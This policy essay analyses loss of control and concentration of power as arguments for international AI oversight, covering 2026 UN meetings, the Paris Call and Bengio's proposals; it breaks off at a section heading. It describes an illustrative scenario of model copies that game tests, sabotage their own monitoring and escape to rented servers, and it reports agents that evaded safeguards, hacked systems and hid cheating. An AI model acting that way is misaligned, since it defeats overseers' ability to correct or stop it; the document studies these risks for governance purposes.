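# Concentration of power and loss of control as arguments for international AI oversight

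## Two risks and the calls for oversight built on them

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means rules, inspection or joint management by an institution that answers to more than one state. No worldwide institution has binding powers of this kind. The case for creating one rests mostly on the fear that an AI system might escape human control and the fear that a person, company or government might use AI to dominate everyone else. In the autumn of 2026, heads of government, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and the chief executives of leading AI companies publicly argued versions of this case.

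### What the two risks are

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system that acts against their interests. A rogue AI is a system that pursues harmful goals outside effective human control, whether this happened by accident or because someone intended it. Concentration of power means that one person, small group, company or state gains so much power through AI that no one else can check it.

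In a hypothetical case of loss of control, a company sets several thousand copies of its newest AI model to work on building the successor. Training rewarded the model for passing tests, and it learned to pursue that instead of the company's goals. This is a failure of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An upcoming audit would expose the mismatch. The copies write the company's monitoring software, so they weaken it, then move a working version of themselves onto servers rented with stolen credentials. Engineers notice weeks later. They can switch off the company's own machines, but not the servers in a dozen other countries, whose owners don't know what is running on them.

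The second risk is concentration of power. Suppose a government, or the head of a company, has a model a year ahead of every rival's, and the model does exactly what a group of six people tell it to do. They use it to break into their rivals' networks, to design weapons, and to do the work of the clerks, analysts and soldiers whose refusal used to limit what a ruler could do. At some point their lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it is large enough to defeat or dominate all rivals. They cancel the next election, and because AI does the policing, nobody can undo the arrangement. The result is lock-in, an order of power or values that becomes practically impossible to reverse.

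Nothing malfunctions in the second story. Better alignment would have prevented the first story but not the second, because the six people would still have had an obedient system. An institution that only checks whether AI systems obey could therefore certify the second system as safe.

Both risks concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Many accounts of them assume systems beyond today's frontier, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across a broad range of cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed humans in nearly all of it. Official statements also repeatedly mention weak-actor misuse, in which individuals or small groups use AI to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. This differs from the two main risks because the people responsible have little power to begin with and no AI system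 has to go rogue.

### The argument in five steps

Officials seldom set out the whole case for a common institution in one place, but their statements fit a single chain:

1. Advanced AI gives great power to whoever, or whatever, directs it.
2. That power may escape its makers, or it may serve only them.
3. The harm crosses borders, so a country can suffer it without having built anything.
4. Competition stops any one state from holding back alone.
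5. States therefore need a common institution that sets limits and checks that everyone keeps them.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, made the point in step 3 to the UN Security Council in September 2026, when he described AI outside human control as a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Step 4 rests on race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to cut safety work for fear of being overtaken. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was referring to that pressure when he said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). Step 5 depends on verification, the methods parties to an agreement use to check that the others keep it. Without these methods, a state that holds back has only its rivals' word that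 they are doing the same.

Step 2 requires only one of the two risks, so someone who finds rogue AI far-fetched can still reach step 5 through concentrated power, and vice versa. But the two routes lead to different institutions. A rogue system would cross borders over networks, and technically skilled inspectors might be able to deal with it by testing models, limiting their capabilities and ordering shutdowns. A dominant company or state crosses borders by becoming too powerful for anyone else to refuse. Inspectors would then also have to find out who gives the model its orders, and someone would have to oversee the inspectors.

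People who reject the conclusion dispute different steps of the argument. Sceptics about the evidence dispute step 2, usually its first half, because they doubt that misbehaving AI agents are early signs of systems nobody could stop. Those who want one country or alliance to lead and deter the rest accept much of the danger but dispute steps 4 and 5. They argue that a state that stays ahead has no need to hold back, and that a global body would only slow it down. Others reject step 5 because they fear concentrated power, and think an institution able to halt everyone else's AI would itself have too much of it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence accept steps 1 to 4 and want the institution to forbid the technology. Supporters of joint management accept all five steps and want the institution to supervise or even run the most advanced projects. A further, practical worry is that such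 an institution may not be possible even if it is needed.

### The UN's high-level week, September 2026

At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in New York in September 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to a count by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, reported in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). As the week opened, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-backed body of experts, warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". According to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), the panel was reacting to events that summer, when AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI.

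On the same Monday, 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a short appeal with a group of other governments. Its official text is the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories open with the promise of the technology, then point to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. AI, they write, "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Three requests follow:

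- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

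The signatories propose that this institution set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. The last function is the most distinctive, because a technical measurement would trigger a political meeting. None of the three would let the institution stop a training run, license a company or punish a government. The signatories also leave open who would sit on the body, who would pay for it and which capabilities would trigger a meeting. This is step 5 in its mildest form, since the proposal is only to "explore" such an institution.

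The signatories' closest statement on concentration of power is a warning against "widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This warning is about countries missing out on those benefits, and it barely addresses the risk of anyone gaining too much power through AI.

The official Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names but represents 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. (Counts of 21 and 22 countries also circulated that week.) The group extended beyond Europe, with Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signing as well as Germany, Canada and Australia. By 20 November, Gill put the total at 32 states plus the Commission. The absences mattered more, because the two countries that lead in frontier AI were among them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier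 AI control call*, noted on 22 September that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

According to Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, Guterres used a farewell address on Tuesday to ask for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it the same day. Aguirre welcomed the calls for coordination but found them too slow. He asked each country separately to start enforcing his own list of demands immediately, including licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. So even someone who firmly believes steps 1 to 4 may not want to wait for step 5.

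France convened the Security Council on Wednesday, 23 September. Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked for cooperation against catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The heads of two rival companies then testified. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Both urged the world to keep AI's power from ending up in one company or country, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

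Their practical requests were narrower than their warnings. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, quick and accurate reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. Amodei proposed agreements narrow enough for every country to support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states check one another's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. None of the proposals Xinhua reports would limit how much power a company or a state could gather. Altman and Amodei run two of the companies that might gather it, so their warning about concentration has some weight as an admission.

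Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, ranked the risks in the opposite order. He said the biggest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers may outmatch defenders and that a handful of firms and states may leave all the others behind. He objected to frightening stories about AI and to science-fiction imagery. That objection amounts to a doubt about the first half of step 2, and he made it after an AI agent had attacked his own company in July. To counter the asymmetry, he wanted to spread capability through open-source tools. He also wanted companies to be required to share full records of what their agents did.

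Governments disagreed more about the need for international oversight than about the danger. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, took the companies' testimony as proof that the matter could not be left to them, and promised to seek a single set of global standards when the UK leads the G20 in 2027. Jean-Noël Barrot of France compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He instead offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. In the words the Associated Press quotes, Kratsios denied that the worries justify a new institution but did not call them baseless, so he rejected only step 5.

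China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke against "digital hegemony" by major powers he did not name, and against a technology "clique" that would force other countries to take sides. He plainly meant the United States. He said every country should be free to choose its AI, and he urged states to promote open-source models, which is how China's developers release much of their work. He was arguing from concentration of power, with one state as the danger, and his argument favours China's industry much as Kratsios's offer favoured the American one. Neither Fu's opposition to a bloc nor Kratsios's opposition to a new structure commits his government to letting anyone inspect its laboratories.

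### From Paris to Bridgetown

Companies signed the next text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which France published on 9 November. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". The call does not mention concentration of power.

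The companies' commitments are fairly specific, according to the full text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They will disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use matters for loss of control because, in the scenario of the self-copying model, everything goes wrong before any customer uses the product. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and both sides want faster sharing of information about serious incidents. The developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for stripping the safeguards out of a model, but want to keep the benefits of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

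The Paris Call's commitments are weaker where they involve outside checks. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and oversight remains with national authorities. On international measures, the signatories see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call sets no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth, which is hard to dispute given the wording. The Call is weaker than the Finnish-Norwegian appeal on step 5, but it has the advantage that some of the firms that build frontier models signed it.

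The declaration's wording changed during its first day. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version of 10 November adds verification. The Canadian page lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society signatories, while the Dutch page lists nine states, including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. Neither page lists the United States, China, Google or Meta. President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November.

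China's most striking statement that month was an essay published at home in *Qiushi*, the official theory journal of the ruling Chinese Communist Party. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, they might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and the danger could extend to human survival. The essayist adds that no single country can handle such risks with its own controls and emergency services. The essay thus moves directly from the first half of step 2 to step 3. Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks before the September meetings, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*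 (2026).

The essay also discusses the gap in power between rich and poor countries. 青原 cites World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87 per cent of large models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. The essayist criticises unilateral export controls and "small circles" that bypass the UN, arguing that these make cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment harder. The essay proposes that states work through the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026, and respect each country's right to choose its own model of regulation. They would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This is a cautious programme for an essay that warns of a danger to human survival, and it includes no proposal for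 inspecting frontier laboratories.

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres closed it by asking states for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework within a year, with independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would consist of shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage these alone. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) summarises him as arguing that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology.

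Gill had described the framework three days earlier as "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. Some of what they need is basic, and he cited 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. But overseers of a voluntary framework could inspect only what governments and companies chose to show them, which is less than Guterres's word "oversight" implies.

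Guterres was blunter about concentration of power than any group of signatories. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and that power was leaving states for "a small number of companies and persons". The next day he told the Security Council that commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry were driving an uncontrolled race. He called the concentration of power in a handful of countries and companies worrisome and said that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries that he said earned trust because the public held their makers to account.

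Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, approached the same problem as a customer. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes and called it a condition of the sale. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they enter markets. Both ideas rely on buying power, so a state or group of states could try them without waiting for the United States, China or a new institution. A small island has little buying power by itself, which is perhaps why Mottley also pressed for small states to have a say in the rules.

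The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, and expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, research and civil society took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the global South. Mottley said participants also backed an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

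In early December, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten commitments to a "human-centred" approach grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds conferences, drafted them. Google's signature is notable because the company was absent from the first Paris lists, but the principles are company pledges and create no institution that answers to states.

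### Which risk officials name

| Text or meeting (2026) | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Body or duty requested | Who stayed out or objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Yes, as the main theme | Only as unequal access to benefits | Testing before release; shared incident reports; a possible international institution | US, China, UK, France, Japan and India unsigned on 22 September |
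| Security Council briefings, 23 September | Yes | Yes, from Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue | Common tests, verification, incident reporting | US against new global structures; China against blocs |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Yes, with misuse | No | Shared evaluation framework; shutdown mechanisms; alerts; national oversight | US, China, Google and Meta missing from the first lists |
| *Qiushi* essay, 16 November | Yes, up to human survival | As a gap between countries and as bloc-building | Work through the UN and the Shanghai organisation, starting with low-sensitivity subjects | Not a text for signature |
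| Guterres's framework, 23 November | Yes | Yes, in companies and in a few countries | Framework within a year, with independent oversight | Not yet a text for signature |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | Human control backed by participants | As unequal capacity | Investment in the global South | No negotiated text |

Officials name loss of control more readily than concentration of power. Loss of control appears in every row of the table and is central to both texts that governments signed. Concentration of power, in the sense of an actor no one else can check, appears only where people spoke for themselves, in the briefings to the Security Council and in Guterres's speeches. The signed texts either reduce it to a question of access or leave it out.

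The most likely explanation is diplomatic. Every government can oppose a rogue AI without accusing another government, but criticizing concentrated power means accusing someone, usually the United States, China or a company whose signature the drafters want. Guterres was probably freer to raise it because he needed no company to sign his speeches and was weeks from leaving office.

Speakers who do raise the second risk mean different things by it. Fu Cong meant American dominance. Guterres meant a few companies and countries that answer to nobody, and the *Qiushi* essayist mostly meant poor countries left behind. Hardly anyone described a government or company turning an obedient AI against its own public. That may be the hardest version for an assembly of governments to raise, since any of its members could be the culprit. The requested testing, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms would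 all help to catch a system that disobeys. For a system that obeys the wrong people, the texts contain proposals for wider access and general appeals to accountability, and the institution that UN members are to "explore" has no stated task related to this problem.

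## The case for managing advanced AI jointly among countries

Yoshua Bengio has argued in detail for shared control of AI since 2023. He has proposed regulation, treaties and a network of public laboratories, all based on the view that countries have to deal with loss of control and concentration of power at the same time, because a remedy for one can easily make the other worse.

Bengio's (2025) essay for the series *The Digitalist Papers*, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, divides the catastrophic risks of transformative AI into three categories: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The harm comes from a different source in each category, which suggests that no single remedy will address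 all three. Keeping AI away from weak actors leaves it with strong ones, and neither group is safe if nobody can control the AI. Bengio concludes that societies can flourish alongside this technology only if they recognise that the risks are global and manage transformative AI as a global public good.

### Is advanced AI a global public good?

Economists call a good public if it is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from benefiting, even those who didn't pay. A global public good has both properties across borders. The eradication of smallpox is a standard example, since it protects every country, including those that contributed nothing. Each country would usually rather let others pay for such goods, so without an agreement the world gets too little of them.

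Advanced AI does not fit this definition well. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips and electricity that nobody else can use at the same time. The owner can also close any customer's account. A commercial model is therefore a club good, like a subscription television channel, unless the owner publishes its parameters. A decisive strategic advantage, which governments may want most from AI, is completely rival because only one side can have it.

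Safety from rogue AI fits the definition of a global public good much better than AI does. A developer that delays a risky model bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone alive shares the benefit. A statement by scientists who met in Venice in 2024, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, applies the term to AI safety and not to AI.

Safety from rogue AI depends on the world's least careful developer, because a single rogue AI could reach every country. Economists call this a weakest-link good. A few cautious states can't secure it by becoming more cautious. But if one laboratory found a reliable way to stop rogue AIs, everyone could benefit. This is a good reason to want both rules that bind every country and a few excellent laboratories working on defence, and Bengio asks for both.

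Bengio's own use of the term is broader than the Venice one. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, he said in a talk that advanced AI, and especially AGI, must be "managed as a global public good" and not left solely to markets or geopolitical rivalry. This is best read as a proposal about how to treat the technology. Governments sometimes give away things they could withhold. For example, the United States lets the whole world use its GPS satellites, though it could restrict the signal.

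In his 2024 blog post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio asks why countries in the global South would sign an AI treaty. He answers that the treaty must rule out using AI for domination, including economic domination, and must share the benefits globally. Such a commitment would be firmer than voluntary sharing, which a country could end whenever it liked.

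### Four threats and four interventions

Bengio set out the dangers most systematically in a 2024 paper for the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, separates four threats because their remedies may differ, and asks for solutions to each "that do not worsen the others":

- Adversaries could use advanced AI for mass destruction, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or through cyberattacks.
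- AI could undermine democratic processes. Bengio cites an experiment in which people debated by text without knowing whether their opponent was human. When the model GPT-4 could see a person's Facebook page, it changed opinions substantially better than human debaters did. Bengio expects further training to make such systems more persuasive, and planning ability to make them more dangerous.
- Whoever controls the first superintelligence could end the rule of law. Modern democracy, he argues, depends on the fact that no single person can easily defeat a majority who can communicate and organise. A superintelligence could cancel that advantage, and its owner could use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building one.
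- Humans could lose control to rogue AIs. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't pursue the goal once someone has switched it off.

The second and third threats both belong under concentration of power in the 2025 scheme. The first threat has changed more. In 2024 it covered adversaries of every size, which suited a paper about national security, but the 2025 essay separates weak actors from strong ones. Strong actors can be from any country, so they include the reader's own government.

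Bengio then proposes four interventions.

| Intervention | What it involves | Threats it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Safety guarantees that still hold for AGI and superintelligence, ready before companies build either | Adversaries, damage to democracy and, above all, rogue AI |
| Government visibility and control | Regulation, or frontier projects under a secure public umbrella with commercial spin-offs | All four |
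| Multilateral checks and balances | Treaties, new legal limits on power, and publicly funded laboratories at arm's length from governments | Adversaries, the end of the rule of law, rogue AI |
| Verification technology | Ways to check that states keep a treaty, perhaps through AI chips | The arms race that feeds the other threats |

Government control is the most dangerous of these to adopt alone. A secure public project around the world's strongest model would help to keep it from terrorists, but it could also help a president who wanted to cancel an election. Bengio's safeguard is the third intervention, which he says should prevent even a "self-coup", in which a leader already in office seizes unlawful powers. He admits the necessary changes could take years to negotiate. A government could probably take over a laboratory much faster, so it could easily have control well before the checks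 on it are in place.

Bengio thinks that sharing methods for evaluating risks would reduce all four threats, but that other safety research would increase them if everyone had it. A guardrail has to predict harm, and better prediction requires a more capable AI.

### Why Bengio wants to treat the threats together

Bengio writes in the Aspen paper that addressing one threat but not the others "could prove to be a monumental mistake". His main example is a country that races to AGI to get there before an adversary, which could remove the threat from the adversary but leave the other three. The winner would hold the first superintelligence, and nobody would be strong enough to check what its leaders did with it at home or abroad. Fear of the adversary would also give those leaders an excuse to use it. The pressure to win also makes carelessness more likely, which could lead to a rogue AI.

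*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Bengio and colleagues, describes a slower version of the same process. Checking an AI's decisions is expensive, so companies, governments and armies that keep paying people to do it risk losing to competitors that don't. All of them may therefore gradually hand over important roles to AI, without any single moment when it escapes human control.

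Concentrated power, a danger in itself, may also make loss of control more likely. Bengio argues that authoritarian regimes are more likely to let a rogue AI emerge because they lack good ways to correct their own mistakes and care mostly about keeping power. But democracies have also made many dangerous technical mistakes, and Bengio offers little beyond general reasoning to show how much greater the risk would be under authoritarian regimes.

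Unlike racing, open-source release spreads power, but it also puts the most capable models in the hands of terrorists and careless developers, and nobody can recall them afterwards. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, Bengio points out that researchers had stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Yet a single closed system far ahead of all others would leave everyone defenceless if an authoritarian government seized it, or if it leaked or escaped.

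In the 2024 blog post, Bengio makes the argument more generally by distinguishing the control problem, how to make an AI behave as intended, from the coordination problem, how to stop people from abusing AI or taking reckless risks with it. Perfect coordination would make the control problem less urgent, since humanity could agree not to run dangerous experiments. A perfect solution to the control problem would not help with coordination in the same way, because it would give every would-be dictator a reliable tool. This is probably the best argument for putting institutions at the centre, though perfect coordination is unrealistic.

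Bengio takes the case for racing seriously. He believes democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, fears that AGI could bring about an autocratic world government, and calls the competition with China "a tragic dilemma". But he argues that a rogue superintelligence would harm both sides whatever their politics, so each has an interest in the other's safety work. He worries that governments will ignore this because military defeat is a familiar danger, while loss of control still sounds speculative. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post, argues that even a country that expects to win might hesitate, because nobody may recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive until it has passed, and frightened rivals could therefore attack early, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The post proposes a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight instead.

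Bengio argues well that racing and unrestricted release each address one threat while worsening others. He shows less clearly that treating one threat always worsens the rest. Better alignment research, for instance, might leave concentration of power roughly unchanged.

### A network of laboratories

Bengio doesn't expect regulation to be enough, because some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies may skimp on safety, criminals will ignore the law, and legislators may act too late. He therefore wants a "plan B". His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* summarises it as a group of non-profit, non-governmental laboratories that work together to defend democracy, human rights and humanity against rogue AIs. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) gives the full design.

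A coalition of democracies would provide most of the money, but each laboratory would be independent of its government. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories and set their governance and safety standards, and might pool computing power and some of the funding. It would work with a globally representative body that sets safety protocols for all countries, including non-democracies. A link to an institution such as the UN would help protect poorer countries. In the Senate statement, Bengio suggests a board with members from civil society, independent academia and other countries.

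The rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance. Bengio rejects for-profit laboratories because investors would want a growing market share and would discourage the sharing of discoveries. He also distrusts government money with conditions attached, since a government might want to use the results against other countries or its own opponents. The funders would therefore have to negotiate the terms together.

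Bengio wants several laboratories, although one would be simpler to run, mainly to guard against two dangers. If a member country stopped being a democracy, the others would still have AI of comparable power. If a laboratory created a rogue AI, it would face several good AIs that were at least as capable. He also thinks research goes faster when groups try different approaches and share their findings.

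Bengio proposes that the laboratories build AI systems to defend against a rogue AI, and work with national security agencies to deploy the resulting methods. He imagines a rogue AI attacking with large numbers of persuasive fake social media accounts and millions of computer viruses that coordinate in ways no human team could devise, and reasons that people facing an enemy smarter than they are need help that is also smarter than they are. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to guarantee that these defensive systems would stay safe.

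The defensive methods would remain secret so that neither a hostile person nor a rogue AI with internet access could study them and get around them. The laboratories would share advances in AI capabilities only with one another, because the defenders need to be better than anything a rogue's makers could build from published research. Some safety methods would go to every country, and universities and companies would receive safe applications in areas such as medicine and climate. In comments to a US advisory committee on AI, Bengio similarly separated open research on safety and governance from classified research on countermeasures.

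Bengio's proposed network is a serious attempt to address both concentration of power and loss of control, but its defence may not work. In his 2024 blog post, Bengio criticises the idea that good AIs would defeat bad ones if everybody had an AGI. An attacker could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders would still have to find a cure. His own network would face the same problem, although trained defenders with secret methods would have better odds than the general public.

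Sharing methods creates another weakness, because laboratories could all inherit the same hidden flaw and several defenders would then fail together. The laboratories would also have to keep up with the leading companies, which might speed up the race. Bengio warned in the Senate statement that without more progress on control "we must not precipitate an AI race". Beijing might not be reassured, since a group of democracies with secret, superhuman AI closely resembles the "clique" China's ambassador complained about at the Security Council.

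### Would licensing give too much power to a few laboratories?

In the 2023 article, Bengio himself raises the objection that licensing and limits on open-source release could entrench the few companies that develop frontier AI. He writes that if the law allows only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems, the people who control them "may wield dangerously excessive power".

In reply, Bengio proposes changing who controls the laboratories by giving the network a non-profit mission and multilateral governance. For companies, the 2024 blog post proposes boards that include civil society, independent scientists and the international community. Trustworthy outside researchers could examine a company's code without taking a copy. A regulator answerable to voters, rather than a chief executive, would decide which powerful models are safe to release openly. Bengio also notes that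 the cost of training is rising so fast that few organisations will be able to build the best models anyway. On this view, licensing puts conditions on a concentration of power that already exists.

A more cynical version of the objection is that companies exaggerate the dangers so that governments will ban their smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is a good reply about motives, but it does not settle Bengio's worry about effects, because sincere people could still write a licensing law that protects the incumbents.

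The reply works better for the network than for ordinary licensing. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called for licences, compulsory liability insurance and proof of safety that would satisfy independent experts, comparing these with the rules for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Large companies can afford all of these more easily than universities or new firms can. The speech also calls for moving from concentrated power to "real global dialogue", which is much weaker than a seat on the board. To meet Bengio's own objection, a licence would have to depend on who may give the model orders and who can stop them, as well as on whether the model is safe. His earlier proposals include most of what this would require, but the speech leaves it out.

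In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests another way to spread power. Under this model, one or more corporations would develop AGI, with stronger corporate governance, a government framework and shares that investors around the world can buy. This arrangement would probably be easier to reach from where the world is now. But shares would go to people with money, and the commercial pressure that Bengio wants to remove would remain.

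### How Bengio's position changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023, Bengio described rogue AIs as a hotly debated possibility for the coming years or decades. That December, he mainly recommended to the Senate that developers of potentially catastrophic AI be required to demonstrate its safety before full training and deployment. He also wanted an off-switch that a regulator could trigger, and suggested that countries outside an agreement might lose access to the AI supply chain. The Aspen paper kept the laboratory network but gave more space to national governments and verification.

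By early 2026, Yoshua Bengio thought that evidence had emerged for some of the theory. In a Transformer interview, *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*, he said that growing evidence of danger made him more optimistic about cooperation, because each country wants "the other guy to follow some rules". He also complained that concentration of power gets too little attention, citing monopolies and politicians who might use AI against their opponents.

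Part of Bengio's 2023 plan had begun to take shape by then. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe and trustworthy AI. Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero's public money and non-profit status match his design, but it is one organisation with two government funders, and he had called for several laboratories under a multilateral umbrella.

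Bengio's speech to the Security Council was much more urgent. He said that AI agents had already escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. He listed much the same three threats as in the 2025 essay, but no longer mentioned a coalition of democracies or a network of defensive laboratories. He wanted a collective agreement that would bar everyone, including companies and governments, from building AI capable of large-scale harm. He also rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Two weeks later, in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he urged researchers to quit.

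Over three years, the emphasis moved from building better AI among allies to restraining dangerous AI everywhere. This change makes the proposal fairer to countries outside the Western alliance but harder to carry out, because it now needs the agreement of governments that a coalition of democracies would not have had to include.

In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined some 400 scientists from 34 countries in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. The signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, replied that the EU's AI Act is already enough to deal with rogue AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing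 Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign, and blames the recent incidents on engineering failures. Even if he is right, that is a weak argument against the body, because many air crashes are also engineering failures and countries still have common safety standards for aircraft. A more serious limitation is that the reported requests, like the texts governments signed that autumn, do little about concentrated power.

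## The case for an international ban on superintelligence

Bengio's proposed laboratories would build better AI to defend people against worse AI. Supporters of a ban think nobody should build superintelligence for now, however careful or democratic the builder. Their case draws on both fears, because the public would lose whether or not the makers could control a superintelligence. If they couldn't, everyone might die. If they could, a handful of people would hold power that nobody else could check.

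Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. They start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. But they ask governments to accept only that the chance of extinction from AI is around 10 per cent, as many experts estimate. They think that is enough to justify a halt.

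### Why supporters expect loss of control

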